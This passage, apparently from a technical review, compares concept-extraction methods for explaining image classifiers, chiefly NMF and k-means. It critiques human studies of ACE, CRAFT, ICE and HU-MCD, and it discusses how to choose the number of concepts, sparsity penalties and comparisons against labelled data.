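The published standard deviations make it possible to estimate how weak. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they were 9.2 points for NMF and 13.8 for k-means. The difference between the two methods, measured in standard deviations, is

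d = (74.4 − 66.3) / √((9.2² + 13.8²) / 2) ≈ 0.69

This would usually count as a medium to large effect. But with 17 people per group and a threshold of 0.05/3 to correct for the three comparisons, a real effect of this size would reach significance only about one time in three. To detect it 80% of the time, Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 45 people per group.

Together, the three scenarios give stronger evidence for NMF than the separate tests do. NMF's average lead over k-means is 9.5 points. If we assume 17 people in every group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 points, so chance differences between participants probably don't explain the lead.

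Chance differences between concepts might explain NMF's lead over k-means. Each scenario used 20 classes with one target concept per class, but only 15 of these counted towards the score, so one question was worth 6.7 percentage points. NMF's lead was 1.2 questions for ResNet50 on ImageNet, 2.7 for Inception-V3 and 0.4 for birds. If two or three of the k-means targets happened to have a near-identical alternative among the candidates, the whole k-means group would lose points for the same reason, and recruiting more people would not help. A better study would spread its participants over hundreds of concepts.

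K-means may also produce more such rivals. Zhang and colleagues point out that two of its clusters can lie in almost the same direction from the origin, and a person would see these as the same concept twice. They did not check whether this happened in the questions that people got wrong.

The study gives moderate evidence that people can tell NMF concepts apart more easily than k-means concepts when both methods work on positions in the last feature map. It provides little evidence about ACE, which clusters segments.

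### ACE's tests without a rival

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts in two experiments with 30 participants each. In the first, people saw six images and had to find the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and 15 used hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. Participants found the odd image 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones.

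In the second experiment, people chose which was more meaningful, four segments of one concept or four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the answers were among the top two words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". So most people saw the same thing, though they disagreed on whether the concept was the person or just the face.

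The experiments can show that ACE's concepts are coherent, but not that they are more coherent than another method's, because they include no rival extraction method. Even with one, the intruder test could hardly have distinguished two good methods, because participants made on average only 0.1 mistakes in 15 questions with ACE. The random segments are also a weak baseline, because a jumble of unrelated pieces would look less meaningful than almost any group of similar ones.

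The scores also reflect ACE's clean-up, which keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, the ones k-means fits best. Someone who applies the same centres to every segment of a new image would also have to handle segments that fit less well. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, but in the 100 classes they used, none of these ranked among a class's five most important.

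### CRAFT's utility benchmark

Fel, Picard and colleagues asked whether an explanation helps people predict what a network will do. They used a benchmark from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Participants went through three sessions, each with five training images followed by seven test images. During training they saw the network's prediction and an explanation. During the test they saw only new images and had to guess the prediction. The utility of an explanation is

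utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without explanations

Both averages are over the three sessions. A value above 1 means the explanation helped. The benchmark has three scenarios: a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and a classifier that confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
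|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best method with heatmaps only | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT beat ACE in all three scenarios, even without its heatmaps. In the husky scenario, people without explanations predicted the network correctly 62% of the time. ACE raised this to 71%, CRAFT without heatmaps to 85% and full CRAFT to 94%. The gap was smaller for leaves, where people were right 79% of the time with ACE and 85% with CRAFT without heatmaps. Each of these conditions had 22 to 32 participants, according to the CRAFT paper's appendix. The results include no standard deviations, so one can't repeat the calculation above for the gap between ACE and CRAFT.

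No method beat the baseline in the fox scenario, and the concept-based methods made participants less accurate. Participants without explanations were right 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for CRAFT without heatmaps and 47% for ACE. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. CRAFT did better than ACE here only in that it lowered accuracy less. Perhaps the concepts led people to adopt a rule that the network did not follow.

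Removing the heatmaps makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of NMF, since CRAFT and ACE still use different image pieces and importance scores. The number of concepts is unlikely to explain the gap, because CRAFT extracted 25 and ACE starts from 25 clusters.

Even a benchmark that changed only the algorithm would not directly measure whether the concepts are distinct. Suppose a classifier labels every animal on snow a wolf. A user could predict its output almost perfectly from one clear snow concept at the top of the list, even if the other 24 concepts were duplicates. The heatmap results support this reading. Grad-CAM, which marks important regions without extracting any concepts, reached 1.34 in the husky scenario, close to CRAFT without heatmaps and well above ACE.

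### Do sub-concepts make more sense to people?

Fel, Picard and colleagues ran a separate study of recursion, the step in which CRAFT splits a confusing concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. The participants were 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 with no background in it.

First, each participant looked for the intruder among five image crops. The intruder came from a different concept of the same class, which made it harder to spot than a crop from an unrelated image. Participants each answered 15 questions about concepts and 15 about sub-concepts.

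| | Experts | Laymen |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.81% | 67.03% |
| p value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Sub-concept preferred | 76.1% | 74.95% |
| p value of the preference | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Guessing would give 20%, so people clearly saw a pattern in both. Recursion improved scores by about five or six points, but the improvement was significant only for laymen.

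In the second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which set of images suited it better. Both groups of participants preferred the sub-concept about three times out of four. This is less impressive than the p values suggest, because a sub-concept is a narrower set of images similar to the crop, and people would probably prefer such a set whatever method produced it. Splitting a k-means cluster into smaller clusters might well give the same result.

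The first task is more informative about NMF in general. Even the experts failed to find the intruder in about 30% of the questions on ordinary concepts, so many of the NMF concepts within a class were not easy to tell apart. The gap between the experts' success rate of about 70% and ACE's 99% doesn't show that k-means gives more distinct concepts, because Ghorbani and colleagues don't specify that their intruders came from the same class, and CRAFT has no clean-up step that keeps only the best-fitting examples.

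### A return to segments and clustering

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, combined the two families. They built on Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), a method by Vielhaben and colleagues in which a concept can be a plane or a larger subspace of activation space instead of a single direction. The new version, HU-MCD, works as follows:

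1. The Segment Anything Model, a network trained on masks that people had annotated, cuts 400 images per class into segments. HU-MCD uses the finest division it offers but ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the image.
2. The classifier processes each segment together with its mask. At each layer after the first convolution, a masking scheme removes values that depend only on the hidden area. There is no grey filling and no resizing.
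3. Sparse subspace clustering groups the activations. It looks for a way to write each activation as a weighted sum of a few others, and puts activations that can help build one another into the same cluster. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per image.
4. PCA within each cluster finds the main directions of its activations. These directions span the concept's subspace.

The clustering step avoids one of the main weaknesses of k-means. In the earlier example, the weak eye patch (2, 0) and the strong one (4, 0) are multiples of each other, so subspace clustering can group them regardless of the distance between them. Each segment still belongs to a single cluster while the method learns its concepts. Afterwards, however, HU-MCD can split any activation a into one part per subspace and a remainder r:

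a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ + r

If only a linear layer with weights w and constant b follows, the class score splits in the same way:

y = w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · aₖ + w · r + b

HU-MCD learns its dictionary by clustering but uses it to encode activations much as a factorization does. The score has a separate term for the part of the activation that the concepts don't capture, so a user can see how much of the prediction the concepts leave unexplained.

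Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD with a version of ICE's matching task. Each of 41 participants answered 15 questions, five for each of three methods. They could choose up to three candidates, or none if nothing seemed to match. They also marked which candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
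| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD had significantly more correct matches than ACE or MCD (p < 0.001 for both), and ACE had more than MCD (p = 0.029). Because every participant saw all three methods, differences between participants affect these results less than they affect those of the study by Zhang and colleagues.

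People recognised half of MCD's concepts, more than for ACE, but matched fewer than a third correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues observed that MCD's concepts within a class looked very similar, so people knew what each one showed but could not tell which one the highlighted area belonged to. Descriptions of different MCD concepts were also almost as similar as descriptions of the same concept, which fits this explanation.

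The 39-point gap between HU-MCD and MCD can hardly come from the choice between clustering and factorization, because both methods use sparse subspace clustering followed by PCA. They differ mainly in the image regions they use. MCD uses positions in the feature map and highlights block-like areas, while HU-MCD uses segments with clean outlines. Part of HU-MCD's advantage may come from the display alone, because a neatly cut-out wheel is easier to match than a blurred square around it. The gap is about four times NMF's average lead of 9.5 points over k-means in ICE's study.

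ACE's 43% also helps to interpret its 99% in the intruder test. The participants and networks differed, but the intruder test was also easier. It measured only whether a group of segments looked coherent, while the test with the 43% result measured whether people could tell the group from four other concepts of the same class.

Grobrügge and colleagues then measured faithfulness by masking concepts in 500 validation images from ten classes. In the deletion test they hid the most important concepts first, and in the insertion test they started with the image hidden and revealed the most important concepts first. The network's accuracy changed faster with HU-MCD's concepts than with ACE's in both tests. HU-MCD also did better than MCD overall, though the two were about equal in parts of the insertion test. In that test, ACE did little better than a random order. ACE was partly handicapped because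 it ranks concepts once for a whole class, while HU-MCD ranked them separately for each image.

The study included neither ICE nor CRAFT. NMF applied to the same segments with the same masking might have matched or outperformed HU-MCD. The study also used ten classes, most of them easy to tell apart, so the results may not carry over to finer distinctions such as those between bird species.

### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

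The largest human study of NMF concepts compares them with single neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, final version 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues collected 16,835 responses from 481 people in three experiments on the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or an NMF concept vector, along with nine contrasting images, and then decided which of two new images matched the first group.

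For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, used CRAFT to extract ten NMF concepts from the whole layer's activations, and kept the concept that was most often the strongest in those images. People found the NMF concepts easier to recognise than the neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is good evidence that the visible meaning of NMF directions carries over to images participants have not seen. Colin and colleagues did not test k-means, so their results don't show that NMF is better than k-means. In Klindt and colleagues' computed comparison, k-means directions also did better than neurons.

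Colin and colleagues also found that the choice between neurons and concepts can change which network looks more interpretable. ResNet50 ranked above VGG16 only when people judged NMF concepts. They attribute this to superposition, which they found to be stronger in ResNet50.

The way researchers display a concept also affects these scores. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated concepts on a five-point scale. Adding heatmaps of the pixels that activated a concept raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The researchers had chosen concepts with low ratings for this comparison, so some of the increase may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be closer to average when measured again. Still, if a study shows heatmaps for only one method, they could account for some of the difference in ratings between methods.

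A few studies of language models also make comparisons. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), 14 people interpreted word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews. Their agreement was 0.864 for the new method and 0.59 for a clustering baseline, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Like clustering, the new method assigns each activation to one vector from a learned list, so this result is not evidence against giving each activation a single concept. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used an intruder test, ratings and a prediction task to compare its method with other concept extractors, a kind of comparison the ACE study lacked.

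*ConSim* replaced human participants with a language model that used concept explanations of text classifiers to predict the classifiers' answers. NMF, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis were the most promising extraction methods. Using a language model makes it practical to test hundreds of configurations, but the model may use patterns in a list of words that a person would miss, and it cannot replace people looking at image crops.

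## Experiments that vary the number of concepts and the sparsity

The human studies each fixed the number of concepts in advance. For example, ICE's matching task used ten per class, and CRAFT's benchmark used 25. A different number could have given different results, because adding one concept to a dictionary can change the concepts already in it.

### What a new concept does to the old ones

Adding an eleventh direction to PCA leaves the first ten unchanged, and the new one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. NMF solves for all its vectors together, so the vectors at rank 11 may all differ from those at rank 10.

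K-means must also be rerun when the number of clusters changes. Adding a centre often just splits one cluster in two, but it can rearrange several. For six points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line, the best two clusters are 1–3 and 4–6. The best three are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, so the middle cluster takes one point from each of the old ones.

The five patches from the theory section, (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4), (0, 2) and (3, 3), show the same differences. The first number in each pair is the eye channel and the second is the mouth channel. The squared lengths of the patches add up to 58.

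| Concepts | NMF vectors | NMF error | k-means centres | k-means error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 20 | (1.8, 1.8) | 25.6 |
| 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | (3, 0), (1, 3) | 10 |
| 3 | the same two and any third | 0 | (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) | 4 |
| 4 | the same two and any others | 0 | (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) | 2 |

With one concept, NMF merges both parts into (1, 1). With two concepts, it replaces this vector with the two separate parts. PCA also begins with (1, 1) if we don't subtract the average, but it keeps this direction when we add a second concept, which is (1, −1), or "eye minus mouth". The strong eye is then twice the first direction plus twice the second, and the strong mouth is twice the first minus twice the second. The two directions reconstruct the data perfectly, but neither represents a single part.

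With a third centre, k-means splits its "mouth" cluster. A fourth centre separates the strong eye from the weak one, so the dictionary has two entries for the same part. Separating the two mouths instead would give the same error. NMF doesn't need separate entries, because one vector covers a part at every strength.

### Deep Feature Factorization at successive ranks

Collins and colleagues ran NMF with one to four concepts on the deepest convolutional layer of VGG19, an older image classifier. They used five sets of photographs in which they had outlined the object parts by hand. They kept roughly the brightest quarter of each concept's heatmaps and linked the concept to every part that this area more than half covered. The score is intersection over union: the area that the concept and its parts share, divided by the area that either of them covers. One set showed pyramids with camels in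 front of them:

| Concepts | Pyramid | Animal | Background | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% (whole object) | | | |
| 2 | 56% | 36% | | |
| 3 | 55% | 36% | 27% | |
| 4 | 52% | 37% | 27% | 12% |

Adding a concept leaves the existing ones almost unchanged in this set, but not in a set of elephant photographs. With three concepts, one covers the elephant's back and head, another the torso, and the third the legs. With four, a broad concept covers the torso, back and head, and the other three cover the head, the torso and the legs separately. For motorbikes in a larger dataset, a "person" concept appears with two concepts, is missing with three and returns with four. Collins and colleagues describe the concepts as a hierarchy in which larger parts divide into smaller ones. The gymnast and pyramid examples fit this description, but NMF doesn't enforce a hierarchy.

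The average match with the hand-drawn parts was best at three to five concepts. Collins and colleagues warn that the decline with more concepts comes partly from the outlines, because two concepts that separate ankle from thigh score badly if the outline marks only the whole leg. Fixing each concept's area at a quarter of the pixels also penalises small parts. If a person fills 3% of the pixels, the score can't exceed 3/25, or 12%, even when the concept covers the whole person.

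### Later sweeps

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) built on ICE but shared one dictionary across 4 to 14 bird species. It varied the number of concepts from 5 to 30 and predicted ResNet50's answers from the codes, using either the linear weights that ICE takes from the network or a decision tree trained on the codes.

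Fidelity levelled off after 15 concepts for both methods. Over all settings, the linear weights agreed with the network for 89% of images and the tree for 79%. With only five concepts, agreement could fall to 20% or less for the linear weights, with a steeper fall when there were more species, but it stayed above 50% for the tree. The tree used the same codes, so the codes must have contained information that the fixed linear weights could not use. Poor fidelity at a low rank therefore doesn't prove that the concepts are uninformative.

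*Less is More* (2024) applies NMF to sets of heatmaps instead of activations, with 3 to 250 components. For most classes, the match with human-defined features improved up to 25 components and then got worse. The published method uses ten, which is close to the number of items people can take in at once. Each run stopped after at most 200 iterations, so the largest factorizations may also have been further from a good solution.

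In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, a text model performed about equally well with 10 to 50 concepts, but beyond 20 the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct. Someone choosing the number by accuracy alone would have missed this decline.

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) seems to suggest the opposite. It applies semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the concept vectors, to a model that handles images and text. With 10, 20, 30 and 50 concepts for "dog" and "cat", the concepts matched new images about equally well, and the overlap between concepts tended to fall as their number rose. If the overlap is an average over all pairs, it can fall even as the number of duplicates rises. For example, if the concepts form identical pairs and different pairs don't overlap, the average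 is 1/9 for 10 concepts and 1/49 for 50. Reporting each concept's overlap with its closest neighbour would be more informative.

*ConSim* tried 3 to 500 concepts and picked the best number for each method and dataset on separate validation samples. The best number was often very high, probably because the explanations showed only the most important concepts. A large dictionary is less of a problem if the user reads only the top concepts, although duplicates can still crowd out others there. Some NMF runs timed out with larger numbers of concepts.

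The best number of concepts depends heavily on the test. Three to five concepts matched hand-drawn parts best, fidelity on birds required about 15, and a much larger number often did best in a test that hid the less important concepts.

### Penalising the code

NMF produces some zeros in its codes, but the user can't control how many. Hoyer (2002), in *Non-negative sparse coding*, added a penalty for this purpose. In the present notation, the problem becomes

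minimise ½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ Σ uᵢⱼ, with no negative entry in U or V and every concept vector of length 1

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all the coefficients. Without the condition on length, one could make the concept vectors longer and the coefficients smaller until the penalty was close to zero.

Suppose we encode the five patches using the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. We can reconstruct the mixed patch (3, 3) exactly from the first two vectors, with coefficients that sum to 6, or from the third alone, with a coefficient of about 4.24. Even a small penalty on the sum of the coefficients therefore favours the third vector.

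More generally, when every concept vector has length 1, the coefficients of an exact code add up to at least the activation's length. They equal that length only if a single direction accounts for the whole activation. Given enough vectors, penalised NMF therefore moves towards one concept per activation, which makes it a clustering by direction, like orthogonal NMF.

Hoyer demonstrated the effect on artificial images of 3 × 3 pixels. He built them from ten features: six single bars and four double bars, each made of two neighbouring single bars. Plain NMF found the six single bars at rank 6, but at rank 10 it did not recover even all of those. Six vectors already reconstruct every image perfectly, so learning double bars would not reduce the error. Penalised NMF with ten vectors found all ten features.

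This shows that the penalty can recover combinations, but Hoyer had put the double bars into the data as separate features. In a real network, the penalty would favour "eye and mouth together" if the two often occur together in the same proportion, whether or not later layers treat the combination specially.

The penalty can also distort both the coefficients and the concept vectors. With λ = 1 and the three vectors above, the coefficient of the strong eye falls from 4 to 3, although the patch hasn't changed. If only two vectors are available, the best "eye" and "mouth" vectors each tilt about 6° towards the other, because this reduces the loss on the mixed patch. The "eye" vector then contains about a tenth as much mouth as eye, and vice versa. Combining a strong penalty with too few concepts may therefore make the concepts less distinct than those from plain NMF.

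### Sparse codes and sparse concept vectors

It takes trial and error to find the λ that gives a desired sparsity. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, let the user set the sparseness directly. For a list x of n numbers, he defined

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

The result is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same size. Other work in the field uses the share of zeros instead. The list (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has no zeros, but its sparseness is 0.97. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) reports both measures for this reason. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) remarks that Hoyer's formula arguably measures skewness, though it has the advantage that rescaling the list doesn't change the result.

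Hoyer minimises the usual squared error while holding the sparseness of U, V or both at chosen values. The constraint on U applies to each column, which holds the amounts of one concept across all activations. It therefore limits how widely each concept occurs, but does not directly limit how many concepts a single activation has.

Every column must also have the same sparseness. With the three vectors above, the eye's column is (4, 2, 0, 0, 0), with a sparseness of 0.72, while the combination's column has one non-zero entry and a sparseness of 1. Because these values differ, the constraint rules out this exact solution. In photographs of St Bernards, fur may appear in nearly every crop and a collar in only a few, so forcing both to be equally sparse could distort one of them.

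Making V sparse instead of the codes gives concept vectors that involve few neurons, or few pixels if the data are images. This can have the opposite effect to making the codes sparse. On one set of face photographs, Hoyer obtained parts such as noses and eyes when he set the sparseness of the concept vectors to 0.8, but whole faces when he set the sparseness of the codes to 0.8 and left the vectors unconstrained. The whole faces were much like those from vector quantization, a close relative of k-means. On another set, where plain NMF returned whole faces, raising the sparseness of the vectors from 0.5 to 0.75 produced parts instead.

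However, sparse codes don't always produce components that represent whole objects. On small patches of natural images, plain NMF produced round blobs, while NMF with a code sparseness of 0.85 produced edges and lines.

Sparse codes shorten the explanation of each crop, since fewer concepts have an amount above zero. Sparse concept vectors make it easier to trace a concept to particular neurons. They also make private neurons more likely, which helps NMF to have a unique answer. But if the network spreads each concept over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a sparse vector may cut off part of the concept. The face experiments don't show which constraint suits activations, because a few neighbouring pixels form a visible part of a face, while a few neurons need not form a part of anything.

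### Ways to choose the number

The simplest method, described in *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization*, is to plot the error against the number of concepts and look for where the curve bends. For the five patches, NMF's error falls from 58 with no concepts to 20 with one and 0 with two or three, so the bend is at two. The k-means error falls from 58 to 25.6, 10, 4 and 2 as the number of clusters rises from zero to four, with no obvious bend. The bend shows how many vectors reconstruct the data efficiently, which may differ from the number of things a person would recognise in it.

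Other researchers choose the number of concepts by setting a target for error reduction. The multimodal framework uses 20 concepts because this was generally the smallest number that removed at least half of the error. On the five patches, the same rule would select one concept, since (1, 1) already removes 66% of the error.

A fidelity target is closer to what most users care about, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose the class score is the sum of the eye and mouth channels. With the single vector (1, 1), NMF reconstructs the strong eye (4, 0) as (2, 2), which also scores 4. The scores of the other four patches don't change either, so fidelity is perfect even though the dictionary has merged the two parts.

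Testing on new images only partly guards against choosing too many concepts. The method computes each new image's code from the same activations it then reconstructs, so extra concept vectors usually still reduce the error. A stricter test is to hide individual entries of the activation matrix, fit the factorization to the rest and predict the hidden entries.

The earlier crop of a dog on a lawn is (4, 3, 3), with the fur vector (4, 0, 2) and the grass vector (0, 3, 1). If we hide the crop's second number, NMF can still infer one unit of fur and one of grass from the other two, so it correctly predicts 3. K-means picks the fur centre and predicts 0.

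A dictionary scores well on this test if it captures how neurons vary together. The test can still favour too many concepts if some neurons are nearly identical, because an extra vector for such a group helps predict the hidden numbers without adding anything a person would recognise.

**Stability across restarts.** Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, looked for the number that gives the same groups from different random starts. They worked with gene activity in tumour samples, but the procedure also applies to network activations:

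1. Run NMF 20 to 100 times and assign each sample to the concept with its largest coefficient.
2. For every pair of samples, calculate the share of runs in which both land in the same group.
3. Build a tree of the samples from these shares and measure how well distances in the tree match them. This is the cophenetic correlation, which equals 1 if every share is 0 or 1.
4. Repeat for other numbers of concepts and look for where the correlation begins to fall.

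Brunet and colleagues applied NMF to 38 leukaemia samples. Two concepts separated the two main types of the disease, and three also split one type into its known B-cell and T-cell forms. Four concepts gave another stable group whose biological meaning was unclear, and with five the groups were less stable. When set to two clusters, a self-organising map, which is a clustering method related to k-means, switched between two groupings, while NMF always returned the same one. Fel and colleagues instead found k-means more stable than NMF on activations, but they compared concept vectors from different images, while Brunet and colleagues compared group membership from different starts.

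A second dataset shows the risk of stopping at the first fall in stability. For medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour, the groups were stable at two, three and five concepts but not at four. A group containing seven of the nine tumours of a known subtype appeared only at five. Brunet and colleagues also used prior knowledge, choosing their error measure after seeing that squared error missed a subtype they already knew.

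*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* objects that k concepts need not produce k groups. Two concepts can give four groups: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. In the five-patch example, NMF at rank 2 finds the same two directions every time, but the mixed patch has equal amounts of both, so small differences in scaling decide which group it joins. The procedure would show instability even though the dictionary never changes. When concepts often mix, comparing the concept vectors themselves is better.

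Stability also favours small numbers of groups, because a single group is always perfectly stable. *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models* corrects for this by running the same procedure on shuffled data and choosing the number with the largest gap in cophenetic correlation between the real and shuffled data. From a range of 2 to 11, this gave 9 for the human data and 5 for the mouse data.

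**Silhouette scores.** These are a common choice for k-means. For each activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

with 0 for an activation that is alone in its cluster. The average over all activations is high if clusters are compact and far apart, and it usually drops when k-means splits one concept into near-duplicates. On the five patches it is 0.35 for two clusters, 0.29 for three and 0.13 for four. It therefore picks two, where the "mouth" cluster contains the mixed patch. Silhouette scores assume that concepts form separate groups, so they are a poor guide for activations that contain several concepts.

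### More concepts or recursive splitting

A user who finds a concept too broad can raise the rank of the factorization or split only that concept. CRAFT splits a concept by taking the crops where it is strongest and factorizing their activations again at an earlier layer.

A higher rank keeps all the concepts in one dictionary, but it may change concepts the user had already understood and named. Splitting leaves those concepts unchanged and adds detail only where the user wants it. However, the new sub-concepts belong to a different layer, so their amounts don't simply add to those of the old concepts.

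K-means has a similar trade-off even within one layer. With the six points on a line, splitting one of the two clusters gives an error of 2.5. Running k-means again with three clusters gives an error of only 1.5, but it rearranges both old clusters.

Splitting a concept using an earlier layer can also separate parts that a higher rank can't. For example, an eye and a mouth that always appear in the same proportion at the later layer may appear in different proportions from crop to crop at the earlier one.

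### Signs of a wrong number

When the top images of a concept show two or more things, such as snow in some crops and collars in others, the rank (the number of concepts) is usually too low. If a slightly higher rank separates them the same way in repeated runs, the higher rank is probably better. If they stay mixed at every rank, the network may have merged them before this layer.

Duplicate concepts suggest that the number of concepts is too high. In Collins and colleagues' results, two of the three motorbike concepts were the top and bottom of the wheels. With four concepts for cats, three were on the head. Measuring the angle between concept vectors or comparing their top images can reveal duplicates. The angle is especially useful for k-means, because two centres may differ only in strength, like the strong and weak eyes above.

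A concept used mainly for one image is another warning sign, and such concepts are most likely to appear when the number of concepts approaches the number of images. A user can find them by adding up each concept's coefficients by image and checking whether a single image supplies most of the total. The concept may still be real but rare, so the next step is to look for it in new images.

Background concepts are harder to judge. Collins and colleagues note that a single concept may pick out the background instead of the object, and that adding a second concept can help. At higher ranks, a separate background concept can keep grass or sky out of the object's concepts. If k-means has too few clusters, it may group the background with part of the object. Deleting background concepts automatically would be a mistake, because a classifier may depend on them, as when it recognises wolves by the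 snow around them.

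## Tests against known concepts, other classes and other networks

A user who looks for mixed or duplicate concepts has to rely on their own judgement. Labelled data offer a firmer check, because if people have already marked every wheel or every lake, one can measure how closely an extracted concept matches the marks. But the result depends on the labels as well as the method. Labels that give each image a single class suit k-means, which gives each activation a single concept, while labels for several parts of one image suit NMF.

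### Objects and parts in photographs

Collins and colleagues tested their NMF method, Deep Feature Factorization, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. For each of 20 classes, they gave the method between 69 and 2,008 photographs and used it to locate the object the photographs shared. The method extracted a single concept vector and turned its heatmaps into boxes. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with a hand-drawn box was above 50%.

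NMF located the object in 42.9% of cases on average, compared with 42.0% for the better version of a rival k-means method by Le and colleagues. The k-means method scored higher in 11 of the 20 classes, NMF in eight, and they tied in one. NMF's average is higher mainly because of a few large wins, such as 67% against 45% for dogs.

This is weak evidence about the two families. Le and colleagues clustered the network's channels, whereas ACE clusters pieces of images. Also, NMF's ban on negative numbers only matters with two or more concept vectors. With one, NMF is the same as PCA without subtracting the average, because the activations are non-negative and replacing all the numbers in a PCA solution with their absolute values therefore can't increase the error.

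Another test compared three concepts with hand-drawn outlines of animal parts. Collins and colleagues named the concepts after looking at the heatmaps for five of about 140 images, then scored those names on the whole set. The table gives the average intersection over union for NMF and for a supervised model with built-in assumptions about the size and symmetry of parts.

| | NMF | Supervised model |
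|---|---|---|
| Cow, head | 41% | 42% |
| Cow, neck and torso | 59% | 61% |
| Cow, legs | 22% | 31% |
| Horse, head | 29% | 47% |
| Horse, neck and torso | 55% | 67% |
| Horse, legs | 29% | 38% |

NMF nearly matched the supervised model on two of the cow's parts without being given any outlines. The names were also accurate well beyond the five images, but NMF had used all the images to find its concept vectors, so the test does not cover new photographs. The test also had no clustering baseline. K-means might have done well, because most positions in a feature map of a cow show mainly one part.

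### K-means and NMF on the same image embeddings

In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) ran k-means and NMF on the same data as baselines for their own method, which also uses captions. The data were embeddings (output activations) for 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes from CLIP, a network trained to place images close to their captions. They treated each class as one known concept.

CLIP's embeddings contain negative numbers, which k-means can handle but NMF cannot. For k-means, Gordon and colleagues subtracted the average embedding, ran the algorithm with 500 clusters, and encoded each new image as its nearest centre. For NMF, they made every entry non-negative by adding the absolute value of the most negative number in the dataset, then subtracted that value after reconstruction.

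They repeated the experiment on a large and a small version of CLIP:

| | Better | k-means, large | NMF, large | k-means, small | NMF, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | higher | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Drop in class probability when its concept is removed | higher | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Relative squared error | lower | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Orthogonality of concept vectors | higher | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
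| Share of squared coefficients in the top ten concepts | higher | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

With its original embeddings, the large version of CLIP classifies 75% of the images correctly and the small version 63%. K-means therefore loses a lot of information, and NMF loses nearly all of it. Taken at face value, this result favors k-means more strongly than any other direct comparison.

The error shows that something went wrong with NMF. On non-negative data, as noted earlier, the best NMF solution can't have a larger error than the best k-means solution with the same number of concepts. This still holds after the shift for the data used to fit both methods, because moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the k-means error. If Gordon and colleagues measured both errors in the same way, their NMF run must have stopped far from a good solution.

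The shift also changes what NMF can represent. Suppose two activations are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6. If the lowest number anywhere in the dataset is −5, the shift turns them into (8, 4) and (4, 8), with a similarity of 0.8. A single extreme value can push all the activations towards one shared direction. The NMF concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.77, which is why their orthogonality was only 0.23. K-means started from centred embeddings, so the results in this row reflect the preprocessing as much as the algorithms.

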